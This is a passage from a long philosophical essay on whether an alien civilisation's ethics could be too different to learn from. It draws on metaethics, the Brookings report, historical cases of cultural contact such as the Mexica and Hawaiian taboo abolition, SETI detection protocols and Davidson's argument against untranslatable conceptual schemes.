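# Could an alien civilisation's ethics be too different to learn from?

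## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

An alien ethics is the set of standards by which a non-human civilisation guides and judges conduct. Nobody has found such a civilisation. Astronomers have listened for one since 1960, when Frank Drake pointed a radio telescope at nearby stars, and philosophers have wondered about other reasoning beings since ancient Greece. Playford (2025), in *Exophilosophy*, collects chapters on what humans would owe to aliens and on whether anyone could understand an alien that talked. According to *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), writers on the search for alien intelligence are sharply divided. Some warn against searching or sending messages, while others think humanity has a moral duty to search, in the hope that the findings will help it progress.

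### The expectation and the claims inside it

Many people side with the warnings because they expect an alien ethics to be so foreign that meeting it would unsettle us and teach us nothing. *Alien Ethics*, an essay on Big Think, offers a respectable argument for this view. Physics and chemistry may dictate some basic features of life anywhere, but each higher level of complexity depends more on accidents of one planet's history. Ethics belongs to the level of culture, where the essay calls the search for universals "pretty hopeless". Even the question of whether aliens are peaceful or warlike might be a purely human one.

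Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, asks readers to imagine that humans had evolved more like lions, so that males often felt that circumstances called for killing another male's offspring, and females did not hold it against them. The considered morality of such creatures would presumably look very different from ours, even though lions are fellow mammals. An alien civilisation might also be far ahead of us in science. *Theology and Metaphysics in Sombre, Scientific Times* (2018) suggests that having to acknowledge such pervasive superiority might lead to a "widespread dissolution" of human values and beliefs.

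This line of thought runs together at least four claims:

1. Humans could not understand an alien ethics.
2. Humans could understand it, and it would undermine their own.
3. Its holders would be dangerous, because competition is universal.
4. Reason would not hold them back.

The claim that an alien ethics would be impossible to understand and the claim that it would be dangerous need different evidence, and they partly conflict. Nobody can be persuaded by an ethics that nobody can understand, although its holders might still do plenty of damage in other ways. The claim about danger also assumes that every civilisation competes, which is the kind of universal the Big Think essay says we have little hope of finding. The best-known version of this claim is the Dark Forest, the novelist Liu Cixin's idea that civilisations do best to hide and to destroy any others that reveal themselves. The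 essay reaches a more modest conclusion, that astronomers should be careful about sending messages because its author has no idea what aliens would value. That position is coherent, but not knowing what aliens value is no reason to predict that we would learn nothing from them.

### What "destabilise" and "inform" can mean

"Destabilise" can mean several things. A society's institutions or everyday moral practice may break down, so that courts lose their authority and people stop looking after those they used to look after. The Brookings report of 1960, written for NASA, raised this worry. People may instead lose justified confidence in their moral beliefs without any visible breakdown. Someone may keep promises but no longer be able to say why the belief that promises bind is better supported than its opposite. A debunking argument could have this effect. According to such an argument, a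 belief loses its support because its causes had nothing to do with its truth. News of aliens with a different history and different values might provide material for one.

Fear can do harm even between parties with identical ethics. In a Hobbesian trap, two parties who would both prefer peace attack because each fears that the other will. Contact might also change us against our will, through force, manipulation or improvements we didn't ask for, and well-meaning aliens could do this as easily as hostile ones.

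Losing confidence in our own ethics can be a way of learning. A slaveholder who meets a society without slaves and comes to doubt that slavery is just has lost confidence and learned something at the same time. So an alien civilisation's ethics could both destabilise us and inform us.

"Inform" is just as vague. Aliens might offer new arguments, which humans could weigh on their merits. They might be evidence about what any intelligence comes to value. The evidence would be what beings with a separate origin ended up valuing, so the aliens would not need to communicate with us or even still be alive. They might also have practical lessons, such as how a civilisation can survive its own technology.

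Which of these we could get depends on the kind of contact. Contact here means any event by which one civilisation learns of another, from a detected signal to a meeting. In *The ethics of ET*, Mulgan expects the truth to be fairly mundane, perhaps microorganisms inside an icy moon, a non-random radio signal or the ruins of a dead civilisation. We might learn a lot from ruins about how a civilisation ended but find no arguments in them. We would learn little more from a signal that nobody could decode than that someone had lasted long enough to transmit it.

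### Three views of moral truth

Whether there is anything moral to learn from aliens depends partly on what makes a moral claim true. Suppose that a species thinks it a duty to abandon its old. When a parent reaches a certain age the children lead it up a mountain and leave it there, and the neighbours condemn any family that refuses. (Japanese legend has a practice much like this, though it seems never to have been a common custom.)

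The example needs more detail, because the species may not disagree with us about morality. If food is so short that an infant dies for every old parent kept alive, the species may share the human principle of saving as many of one's family as possible and apply it in harsher circumstances. If it believes that the old wake up young on the far side of the mountain, it disagrees with us about a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes both as ways in which an apparent moral disagreement can turn out to be something else. We need what Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, calls a fundamental disagreement, one that would persist among rational parties who know all the relevant non-moral facts and will adjust their views to new evidence. We will therefore assume that the species has plenty of food and no false beliefs about what happens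 on the mountain.

Moral realism, in the sense that matters here, is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) starts from a looser definition, on which moral claims purport to report facts and some of them are true. Only some accounts add that these facts are independent of human thought. For a realist who accepts that addition, leaving the old on the mountain is either wrong or not wrong. If it is wrong, the species has made a mistake, much as it might about the mass of its own planet, but we could equally be the ones who are mistaken.

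Realism alone does not imply that all sufficiently clever species would end up agreeing, because beings can miss a truth. Street compares the effect of natural selection on our values to the effect of wind and tides on a boat bound for Bermuda. If those forces have no connection with the destination, the boat would reach it only by luck. Street argues that reflection does not correct the course, because people can only test some of their values against others, and the same forces shaped all of them. She intends this as an objection to realism, and realists have replied. David Enoch, for example, argues that if cooperation and social bonds are themselves what is valuable, selection for cooperative creatures would have pushed them towards the truth. But this reply adds a substantive claim about what is valuable, and a realist who wants to predict agreement needs to add some claim of that kind.

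Beings can also see a moral truth and remain unmoved by it, though some philosophers deny this. They hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have at least some motive to avoid it. Others reply that a person might be too depressed, weak-willed or evil to care, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If they are right, an alien could accept that leaving its mother on the mountain wrongs her, and do it anyway, without posing a problem for realism. Realists who derive moral facts from the nature of a species face a further complication. Mulgan points out that on their view a species with a different nature would have different moral facts, so it might have a real duty to abandon its old.

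Constructivists think moral truth depends on what follows from the standpoint of agents who value things, rather than on facts that exist independently of that standpoint. They disagree about how much follows. Kantian constructivists think rational agency by itself creates obligations for every rational being, of whatever species. *Constructivism in Metaethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) presents Onora O'Neill's version, in which a group of agents cannot coherently adopt principles that undermine the agency of any member. Dragging the old up the mountain looks like a clear violation, but it is less clear what O'Neill's test implies for an old parent who climbs up gladly.

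Mulgan takes the Kantian claim to be that motives converge insofar as agents behave rationally, which actual agents don't always do. Greenberg (2011), answering a question on the AskPhilosophers website, is less careful and infers that if Kant is right, no rational species could evolve without sharing the moral judgements of all the others. That seems too strong, since a standard can bind beings who have not worked it out yet.

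Constructivists who follow Hume, such as Street, hold that what an agent has reason to do depends on the values it happens to start from. On this view, it may be true for the species that it should abandon the old, provided that this follows from everything else it values. But if these beings also treasure knowledge that only the old possess, they could be wrong by their own values, and a visitor could point this out. Agreement between species is possible on this view, but nothing about reason guarantees it.

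Moral relativism ties the truth of moral judgements to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. On this view, "It is a duty to abandon the old" is true relative to the species and false relative to most human societies, and no further question remains about who is right. This sounds like the Humean constructivist's verdict, but the two views can disagree about dissenters. A daughter who refuses to lead her father up the mountain does wrong by the standard of her group's practice. For Street, the test is what follows from the daughter's own values, and by that test she may be right.

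Relativists have no reason to expect an alien code to match ours, unless similar circumstances happened to produce similar practices. Among them, Carol Rovane comes closest to the popular expectation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks there may be separate moral worlds, so insulated from one another that teaching and learning between them might not be possible. If so, alien moral arguments would be of no use to us, but we could still learn which values the aliens' history had produced and copy a technique for avoiding nuclear war.

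### Convergence, restraint and incommensurability

Convergence is the claim that intelligent beings with different origins would come to hold the same values or norms. *Alien Axiology*, a forum post that defends the claim, draws on biology. It notes that eyes have evolved independently many times, and argues that limited resources and game theory similarly push all intelligent life towards a common framework of value. Convergence does not require moral realism, because shared problems can produce shared solutions whether or not there are moral truths. It would not prove realism either, since species under the same pressures could all make the same mistake. Other civilisations could also converge on values that humans don't share. Mulgan describes a universe in which every lasting civilisation arrives at values that many humans reject, such as a wish to contemplate the cosmos without imposing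 one's will on it.

A failure to converge would also be evidence, though philosophers would disagree about how to interpret it. Hassan observes that many philosophers have argued that if there are fundamental moral disagreements, moral realism is false. If that is right, a single well-fed and well-informed species that continued to abandon its elderly would count heavily against realism. Realists could reply that emotion and self-interest had distorted either the aliens' judgement or ours.

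Restraint means refraining from harming or taking from others when one could do so and gain by it. A civilisation that leaves Earth alone because the journey would take too many resources, or because it has no use for anything here, is not showing restraint. Generous values do not guarantee restraint. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) contrasts a selfish ethics with a universalist one, which gives equal value to certain things, whichever civilisation has them. A universalist civilisation that set out to maximise the total welfare of sentient beings would, as Mulgan notes, want to fill the galaxy with happy creatures, and it might want our planet for the purpose. Conversely, a species that abandons its old might still leave other civilisations' property alone.

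Two outlooks are incommensurable when they share no common terms for comparing them. The dispute about the old does not qualify so far, because both sides can state it. It might qualify if the species did not classify what happens on the mountain as abandoning anyone. J. David Velleman argues that communities construct their types of action differently, so two communities may have no common set of acts to disagree about. A person might still come to understand two incommensurable outlooks from the inside, as people learn two languages that do not translate neatly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alasdair MacIntyre even holds that people can sometimes use imagination to see that a rival and incommensurable tradition is rationally superior to their own.

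### The silence, and what can count as evidence

No contact has occurred. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *I'm very optimistic there's life out there* (2026) reported in October that there was still no sign of life beyond Earth. Gunn (2026), in *These two signals are the closest we've come to alien contact*, describes two candidate signals. The "Wow!" signal of August 1977 lasted 72 seconds, and later searches never found it again. An Australian telescope picked up the other, BLC1, in 2019 from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun. That signal was also there when the telescope pointed elsewhere, so it was almost certainly radio interference. The Pentagon's office for unidentified anomalous phenomena has investigated hundreds of reports. Brown (2026), in *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*, writes that the office has no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial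 beings or technology in them, though hundreds remain unresolved.

The Fermi paradox is the tension between this blank record and the expectation that technological civilisations are common. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" at Los Alamos in 1950. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) sets out the reasoning behind the expectation. Planets are common, the laws of physics and chemistry are the same everywhere, and life appeared early on Earth. Technology took most of Earth's history to develop, but the average rocky planet in the Galaxy is about seven billion years old, so civilisations that developed at our pace should have an average head start on us of 2.5 billion years.

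Mulgan sorts the proposed explanations for why we see no alien civilisations into four groups. Life may be rare, or intelligence may be. Civilisations may be unable to spread among the stars, because they destroy themselves or run short of resources. Or they may be able to spread but choose not to, possibly for ethical reasons. The last two explanations share a weakness, because a single civilisation that did spread would undermine either one. Crawford raises this difficulty for the zoo hypothesis, which holds that advanced civilisations hide from us and leave Earth undisturbed. They could be showing restraint across the galaxy, but there seems to be no reason why many independent civilisations would all follow the same rule. Crawford concludes that such civilisations have probably been rare.

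The silence is weak evidence about aliens' values. Crawford supposes that one civilisation arises in the Galaxy each year and lasts a thousand years. About a thousand would then exist now, and the nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, plausibly beyond the reach of present searches. Some ten billion would have come and gone, which is why Crawford wants to look for their debris in the Solar System. Until someone finds debris or a signal, the silence is consistent with either peaceful or murderous neighbours, though it best fits an empty Galaxy.

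The evidence on alien ethics is indirect. A thought experiment can refute a claim about all possible minds by describing one coherent mind that contradicts it, but it cannot show how common such minds are. Formal models, mostly from game theory, can show what follows from assumed motives but not whether anyone has those motives. Contact between human societies has actually happened, and historians can trace its effects on real institutions. But both parties were always human, so the historical record is evidence of what contact does to a society and hardly any evidence of what an alien would value.

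## The Brookings report of 1960 and what contact did to human societies

The best-known appeal to the record of human contact comes from a report that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, delivered to NASA in November 1960. NASA wanted a long-term programme of research on how the peaceful use of space might affect society. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, directed the work and was mainly responsible for the final draft. He and seven collaborators from Brookings, industry and the universities interviewed more than 200 people. *Summary of Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities* (Michael, Baranson and colleagues, 1960) states that the aim was to set out the questions social scientists ought to study, not to predict what would happen.

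### Two pages on alien life

Most of the report deals with weather forecasting, communications satellites and the space industry. According to the Brookings Institution's *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life*, only about two of the report's 186 pages concern the discovery of alien life. Those pages include the ideas that the news might bring humanity closer together and that aliens might become just one more fact of life.

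In its best-remembered sentence, reprinted in Gizmodo's *The Brookings Institution Gave NASA Advice About Extraterrestrial Life*, the report claims that anthropologists have records of many societies that were sure of their place in the universe and disintegrated after dealing with strangers who held "different ideas and different life ways". It says others survived, usually by "paying the price of changes in values and attitudes and behavior".

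On this account, different ideas and ways of life did the damage. In the official summary, however, Michael and colleagues write that societies disintegrated when confronted by a "superior society". If strange ideas can make a society disintegrate, an alien ethics received by radio could do the same. But if these societies collapsed because a stronger neighbour took their land, their collapse isn't evidence about ethics, and we would be safe from aliens who could only send messages.

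The text offers little help in choosing between them. The references are in a separate volume, *Footnotes for Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities* (Michael, Baranson and colleagues, 1960). Its notes on alien life contain no example of a society that disintegrated and no source for the claim that many did. The closest they come is a suggestion to compare how "primitive societies" had responded to technologically advanced ones, followed by the remark "Some thrived, some endured, and some died." The comparison that would have supported the famous sentence had only been proposed. Margaret Mead and other anthropologists reviewed parts of the draft, so the claim may have rested on real knowledge, but readers cannot check it.

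The warning also fits badly with the kind of contact the report anticipated. The societies in anthropologists' files had generally met strangers in person, but the report expected any discovery in the following twenty years to come by radio telescope, or possibly from artefacts on the Moon or another planet. It set aside face-to-face meetings because they would change the world so much that there was no point in proposing research on them.

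In the notes, Michael and colleagues also say they see no obvious reason to think we would learn much from a superintelligent species, especially if its bodies and minds were very different from ours. They mention a speculation that scientists and engineers might be hit hardest, since a deeper understanding of nature could ruin their theories, whereas human motives and aspirations would presumably remain a human subject. On that reasoning, contact would threaten our scientific theories more than our ethics.

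### Hawking's Columbus

Stephen Hawking gave the most famous version of this warning in a 2010 television series, when he said that a visit from aliens might turn out for us as Columbus's landing in America did for Native Americans. He imagined nomads who had used up their own planet's resources and were looking for other planets to exploit. He repeated the comparison in a 2016 film and advised caution about answering a signal. He did not object to listening for signals, and in 2015 he helped launch Breakthrough Listen, a large private search.

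The comparison is fair as a warning about force. On Hispaniola, where Columbus founded his first settlements, the Spanish made the Taíno mine gold and grow food for them. The island probably had several hundred thousand people in 1492, though estimates vary enormously. A Spanish count in 1514 found about 26,000 Taíno. The first recorded smallpox epidemic reached the island only at the end of 1518. Other diseases may have come sooner, but forced labour, hunger and violence clearly caused a large share of the deaths. Historians do not attribute any of the deaths to doubts that Spanish ideas raised among the Taíno.

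Hawking's warning therefore gives us reason to fear powerful visitors, whatever their ethics. If the aliens only send a message, the warning doesn't apply unless our reply brings them here.

### The Mexica: disease, weapons and allies

The Mexica, who dominated the Aztec empire, seem to fit the Brookings sentence better. They had an elaborate religion and a firm sense of their place in the universe. Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in April 1519, and the Mexica capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521.

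An old explanation of this collapse is that Moctezuma, the Mexica ruler, took Cortés for the returning god Quetzalcoatl and lost his nerve. Tzvetan Todorov gave a subtler version in *The Conquest of America* (1982), arguing that the Mexica were used to interpreting events through omens and precedents, and so were at a loss when faced with strangers who had no precedent. If that were right, merely encountering an unfamiliar people would have helped bring down an empire.

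The evidence for it is poor. The full story about Quetzalcoatl appears only in accounts written decades after the conquest, and the historian Camilla Townsend has argued that it was largely a later invention. The Mexica did not behave like people paralysed by their world view. They drove the Spanish out of Tenochtitlan in June 1520, killing hundreds, and the next year they held the city through a siege of more than two months.

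Power explains much more, although historians disagree about which kind mattered most. Cortés landed with about 500 men. By the siege he had perhaps 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had been at war with the Mexica for decades. Smallpox reached the capital in the autumn of 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, after he had reigned for about eighty days. The Spanish also had steel, horses and cannon, and they built thirteen small warships to control the lake around the city and cut off its food.

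None of these causes looks sufficient alone. The Spanish had much the same weapons when the Mexica routed them in 1520, and the Tlaxcalans had never defeated the Mexica on their own. Smallpox killed Tlaxcalans too, including one of their chief rulers, so it did not simply favour one side, although most of the Spaniards were immune. Townsend gives most weight to technology, while Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), puts disease and the divisions among indigenous peoples alongside steel. A defender of the Brookings sentence could perhaps count the Tlaxcalans' willingness to join Cortés as an effect of contact on a society's loyalties, although they were hostile to the Mexica long before they had heard of Spain.

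"Disintegrated" is also a doubtful description of what followed. The empire ended, and epidemics killed most of the population over the next century. But James Lockhart, who worked from documents in Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica and their neighbours, found that local communities kept much of their system of government and landholding for generations under Spanish names.

In 1524 twelve Franciscan friars argued about values with surviving Mexica priests, telling them that their gods were false. Another friar, Bernardino de Sahagún, compiled an account of the exchange forty years later. In it, the priests answered that these gods had given their people food and rain, that their ancestors had handed down the rites, and that losing political power was enough without losing their gods and rites as well. Sahagún had his own purposes and probably tidied the exchange. But if anything like it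 occurred, the priests understood the foreign doctrine well enough to reply to it and were not persuaded. The friars then had the temples pulled down, so we can't know what persuasion alone would have achieved.

### Hawaii: a taboo system ended from within

Foreigners brought guns and diseases to Hawaii too, but no foreign power ruled the islands when Hawaiians abolished the central rules of their religious law. Under the taboo system, or *kapu*, men and women could not eat together, and women could not eat pork, coconuts or most kinds of banana. Serious breaches carried the death penalty. Kamehameha, the king who had united the islands, upheld these rules until his death in May 1819. In November his son Liholiho broke them by eating with the women at a feast.

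Liholiho's mother, Keōpūolani, had pressed him to do it, and so had Kaʻahumanu, Kamehameha's widow, who now shared power with the young king. Liholiho then ordered the temples and the images of the gods destroyed, with the support of the high priest, Hewahewa. His cousin Kekuaokalani fought for the old order and died in battle in December. The first American missionaries arrived the following spring and found that much of the religion they had come to destroy was already gone.

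One explanation is that Hawaiians had watched foreign sailors break taboos freely since James Cook's arrival in 1778 and come to no visible harm. Hawaiian women who went aboard the ships ate with the men and sometimes ate forbidden food, as the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins has described, and no god struck them down either. People who saw this could tell that the expected punishment had not come, even if they neither understood nor admired British morality.

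If a rule rests on the prediction that breaking it brings harm, visitors can undermine it by breaking it and staying healthy. Aliens could presumably undermine some human rules in the same way. On this account, the Hawaiians lost a belief about what the gods would do, so their case is no evidence that contact can undermine a moral belief that doesn't rest on such a prediction.

The date is hard to explain this way, because Hawaiians had already been watching foreigners eat with women for forty-one years. Believers could also easily reply that foreigners answered to other gods. Alfred Kroeber, another anthropologist, suggested in 1948 that the Hawaiians had grown tired of their system, a kind of cultural fatigue. This may be true, but the main evidence for the fatigue is the abolition it is supposed to explain.

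Political explanations better explain the timing. The taboos kept Kaʻahumanu out of the temples, where male chiefs conducted rites tied to authority and war. Kamehameha had also left the care of his war god to Kekuaokalani, a potential rival to Liholiho. Abolishing the old rites removed a barrier for Kaʻahumanu and deprived Kekuaokalani of a source of power, and Kamehameha's death gave her the opportunity. Other historians stress the sandalwood trade, which gave chiefs a source of wealth outside the old order, or the epidemics, against which the gods had offered no protection. Hawaiians had also heard that Tahiti's king had given up the taboos and turned to Christianity a few years before. So Hawaii abolished its taboos before missionaries arrived there, but after Christian influence had reached the region.

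These explanations are compatible. Decades of unpunished violations probably made abolition thinkable, and the struggle over the succession determined when it happened. If so, contact changed Hawaiian values partly through example, without conquest or preaching, and Hawaiians themselves decided how to respond.

Hawaiian women could now eat what they liked in whatever company they liked, so for them the change in values that the Brookings report called a price was at least partly a gain. The kingdom lasted until 1893, when a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew it while American marines stood by. In the meantime, diseases brought by foreigners did far more harm to Hawaiians than the loss of the taboos did.

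### Ancient Greek texts in medieval Europe

Ships and germs complicate every case of contact in the Americas or the Pacific, but not cases where a society learns from a dead civilisation's books. Astronomers who search for alien signals have long compared a message from space with the recovery of ancient Greek learning in medieval Europe. Ben Finney, an anthropologist, often heard the comparison when he worked in NASA's search programme in the mid-1980s. The astronomers used it to answer people who asked what anyone could learn from a message sent centuries ago if conversation was impossible. Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley examined the comparison in a chapter of Vakoch's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2014).

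Western Europe largely lost Greek philosophy and science after the Roman Empire collapsed there in the fifth century, but scholars in the Byzantine and Islamic worlds kept both alive. From about the twelfth century, Western Europeans recovered them from Greek manuscripts and from Arabic versions in Spain and Sicily, which mostly Jewish scholars translated into Latin. Ibn Rushd, a Muslim philosopher in Spain, wrote commentaries that showed Jewish and then Christian readers how powerful a thinker Aristotle was. Thomas Aquinas commissioned translations directly from the Greek. Finney and Bentley describe the resulting scholastic philosophy as an effort to synthesise Aristotle and Christianity.

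Robert Grosseteste, an English bishop, completed a Latin translation of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* in the 1240s. Its Christian readers had been taught to be humble, but here they met a pagan ideal, the great-souled man, who claims high honours because he deserves them. Aquinas reconciled the two by arguing that people may think themselves worthy of great things because of the gifts God has given them, but should think little of themselves because of their own failings.

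Not everyone wanted a solution. Church authorities in Paris banned lectures on Aristotle's natural philosophy in 1210. In 1277 the city's bishop condemned 219 propositions, many of which he associated with Aristotle's admirers. One was that happiness is found in this life and not in another.

Some people in authority did find the foreign ideas destabilising, but the bans had limited effect, and by 1255 the arts faculty at Paris required its students to study Aristotle. Of the three cases, this one best shows the effect of foreign ideas that arrive without a foreign army, ships or settlers. Unlike the people of Tenochtitlan, readers could choose to end the contact. The ideas caused a long quarrel and changed some minds, and the institutions that argued over them survived.

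The Greek case has an obvious weakness as a model for contact with aliens. Finney and Bentley describe the ancient Greeks, their Arab, Byzantine and Jewish successors, and the medieval Europeans as close cultural cousins of one biological species, who could readily learn one another's languages. Their answer to whether the case is a useful guide to an alien transmission is a "highly qualified maybe". Christian thought had also absorbed a good deal of Greek philosophy long before the new translations. Some of Aristotle's ethics was unfamiliar to a thirteenth-century monk, but it included virtues he already knew, such as courage and justice.

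### The Encyclopaedia Galactica and the Maya script

Some astronomers hope for much more than the Greeks provided. In *Cosmos* (1980), Carl Sagan imagined an "Encyclopaedia Galactica", a name he took from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. It would hold knowledge about many civilisations, and a young species with a radio telescope might learn to read it. On this view, contact would be more like gaining access to a library than like the arrival of Columbus.

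The astronomer Jean Heidmann defended a version of the idea at a conference in Jerusalem in 1994. He said that civilisations wanting to share their knowledge could skip primers in mathematics and transmit their encyclopaedia, which any truly intelligent recipients would decipher with powerful computers. He was replying to a paper by Finney, which had caused an uproar by suggesting that decipherment might be much harder.

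Finney's example was the writing of the ancient Maya of Mexico and Central America. Scholars worked out its numbers and calendar fairly early, and some speculated that the rest would also be mathematics and astronomy. This would have made the Maya inscriptions a convenient model for a scientific message from space. But scholars could not read the rest for more than a century, because most took the signs for pictures of ideas. The same assumption had delayed the reading of Egyptian hieroglyphs and let the seventeenth-century Jesuit Athanasius Kircher attach whatever meaning he liked to them. In both cases the signs turned out to record a spoken language. When scholars could read the Maya inscriptions, they found that many dealt with kings, dynasties and wars.

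The record of decipherment is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn an ethics from a signal. Scholars could read the Maya calendar while the politics in the inscriptions remained obscure, and we might likewise decode the arithmetic in a message from space quickly, but its senders' opinions about justice very slowly or never. The people who deciphered the Maya script also had help that astronomers would lack. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages, and a sixteenth-century Spanish bishop, Diego de Landa, had asked Maya informants about their signs and written down the answers, though he misunderstood some of them. To decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs, Champollion had the Rosetta Stone, with the same text in Greek, and knew Coptic, a descendant of ancient Egyptian.

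A signal would come with no living speakers and no parallel text in a human language, unless the senders supplied a substitute. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can translate a language without interacting with its speakers. A computer specialist at the Jerusalem session agreed with Finney on the practical point, saying that a totally alien message would need a key.

Even if we could read an alien civilisation's account of its ethics, the senders would have chosen what to include. Maya kings commissioned inscriptions about their own victories, and the senders may be no more candid. We could still assess their arguments, because an argument's soundness does not depend on the honesty of whoever makes it, but we would have little way of checking whether they lived by the ethics they described.

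### How people say they would react

Psychologists have done surprisingly little research on how people would react to the discovery of alien life. The Brookings notes include a small early survey from 1960, in which Jiri Nehnevajsa and Albert Francis asked about 100 legislators and 100 university students in both Brazil and Finland about the political effects of various developments. Among Brazilian legislators, 15 per cent thought that the discovery of civilised alien life would improve the chances of reconciliation between East and West, compared with 5 per cent of Finnish legislators. One in five Finnish students thought it would make a third political force more likely, and about as many thought it would strengthen the status quo. Apart from a few such answers, respondents expected the discovery to leave world affairs unchanged. Michael and colleagues also mention magazine readers who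 answered many other speculative questions in detail but mostly left the one about superior aliens blank.

The most careful recent work concerns microbes. In *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?* (2018), Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues first used software to count emotional words in 15 news articles about possible signs of life beyond Earth. Positive words made up 1.33 per cent of the text and negative words 0.50 per cent. The researchers then asked about 500 Americans online to imagine that scientists had just found microbes beyond Earth, and to describe how they and humanity as a whole would react. When participants described their own reactions, 5.1 per cent of their words were positive and 1.3 per cent negative. For humanity's reactions the figures were 3.8 and 3.0 per cent, so participants expected other people to react less positively than they would.

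In a final study, 256 people responded to a real newspaper story about the 1996 claim that a meteorite from Mars contained fossil microbes. Their responses were more positive than negative, and this lean was stronger than in responses to a story about artificial life made in a laboratory.

These results are evidence against a general panic at the mere news of alien life. In a national poll cited by Kwon and colleagues, a quarter of Americans had expected such a panic. Even for a discovery of microbes, the evidence is limited, because people don't always predict their feelings well and counting cheerful words is a crude measure of what someone thinks.

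The gap is much wider for ethics, because bacteria have no moral opinions. Kwon and colleagues knew of only one earlier empirical study of psychological reactions, and it concerned hypothetical contact with an intelligent species. The theologian Ted Peters also surveyed more than 1,300 people about the discovery of an alien civilisation. Most religious respondents thought their own beliefs would survive it, though they were less confident about other people's. But Peters asked about the existence of aliens, and the aliens' arguments might still shake a believer who was untroubled by their existence.

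A more relevant experiment would describe an alien moral code in some detail, including the aliens' reasons for it, and measure participants' confidence in their own moral views before and after. It would still measure only how confident people felt, which can differ from how confident they should be.

### Anthropologists' objections and the rules for a detection

Anthropologists and historians have been warning astronomers about such comparisons for decades. In 1991 and 1992 NASA's search programme held workshops on the cultural side of its work, and a group of mostly historians, with Finney as its anthropologist, produced recommendations that Vakoch's volume reprints. The group advised NASA to treat analogies from human history as rough guides, not precise predictions, and to concentrate on cases in which ideas had passed within or between cultures rather than on physical encounters. By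 that standard, the arrival of Aristotle's works in Paris is a better guide to a radio signal than Cortés's arrival in Tenochtitlan, and Hawking's comparison with Columbus is relevant only to a visit.

The usual examples are also not independent of one another. Most come from a few centuries of European expansion, when Europeans with similar ships, diseases and ambitions reached one place after another. Even from a hundred such cases, we would learn a good deal about early modern Europe but rather little about contact in general.

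Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist at York University in Toronto who trained as an archaeologist, has a more general objection. *What Happens After First Contact?* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026) summarises a talk she gave in March. Archaeologists learn not to speculate freely about people they cannot interview. Researchers who look for aliens have almost no data, and Denning thinks they risk filling the gap with speculation that will later shape how everyone interprets a real discovery. If she is right, people who have heard about Columbus for sixty years may mistake a signal for an invasion, and those who grew up on the Encyclopaedia Galactica may be just as quick to see a gift. Denning also asks when looking for evidence of another society's activities becomes surveillance, an ethical question about our own conduct that people tend to neglect when they focus on danger.

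Denning helped to revise the rules that astronomers have agreed to follow if they find signs of an alien civilisation. The International Academy of Astronautics adopted the rules in 1989 and shortened them in 2010. More than 350 researchers and practitioners took part in the latest revision, dated 1 June 2026 (International Academy of Astronautics, 2026).

Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), discoverers should first try to confirm a detection, ideally with other organisations and different instruments. They need not disclose these checks until they have a confirmed result, which they should then report promptly and in full to the public, other scientists and the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Nobody should reply until international consultations on whether to answer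 and what to say have taken place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. The academy will maintain a committee to advise on the wider implications, with members from ethics, law and the social sciences as well as astronomy.

The declaration has no legal force. *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI, deepfakes* (Cooper, 2026) quotes the declaration's lead author, the astronomer Michael Garrett, who is "pretty sure" that his own committee would advise against a reply. He also doubts that any international body is ready for the social consequences of direct contact. The rules do not cover messages that people send before any detection, so anyone can broadcast to the stars today without breaking them.

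Michael and his colleagues wanted research on when leaders might tell the public about such a discovery and when they might withhold it. The International Academy of Astronautics has since chosen openness. Its declaration asks that the formal report of a confirmed detection include any information the discoverers have found in the signal. If that information included a moral code, astronomers who followed the declaration would publish it with the rest of the data.

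## Davidson's Plutonians: can an ethics be impossible to understand?

Publishing an alien moral code would achieve little if nobody could ever understand it, and many people expect this of any code from another world. The best-known argument against them is in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, by the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1974). It argues against the idea that different peoples, or scientists in different periods, may organise their experience with concepts so different that no translation between them is possible. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called such outlooks incommensurable, which Davidson took to mean "not intertranslatable".

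Davidson noticed that people who claim two ways of thinking are too different to compare usually manage to describe both. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi, a Native American language, could not "be calibrated" with English, and then used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. An ethics that a traveller could explain to us might be very strange, but we could understand it. The popular expectation of an incomprehensible alien ethics therefore requires one that no traveller could explain.

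### Saturnian and Plutonian

Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian. It might still be impossible to translate Plutonian into English, because small differences at each step may add up. With enough planets in between, we could apparently reach a language that shares nothing with ours. Its speakers might have a morality that their neighbours could discuss with them but never explain to us.

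Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. If she told us she was translating Plutonian, we would be relying on our own translation of her Saturnian into English. And if her activity looked nothing like translation to us, we should wonder whether we had understood her, since the word we took for "translating" might mean something else.

Better evidence that the Plutonians are talking would tend to reveal some of what they are saying. If a Saturnian trader sent a message to Pluto and received a shipload of ice on the agreed date, year after year, we would have good reason to think that Plutonian is a language. But the trader could then tell us that the message had ordered ice, and we would have translated a little Plutonian.

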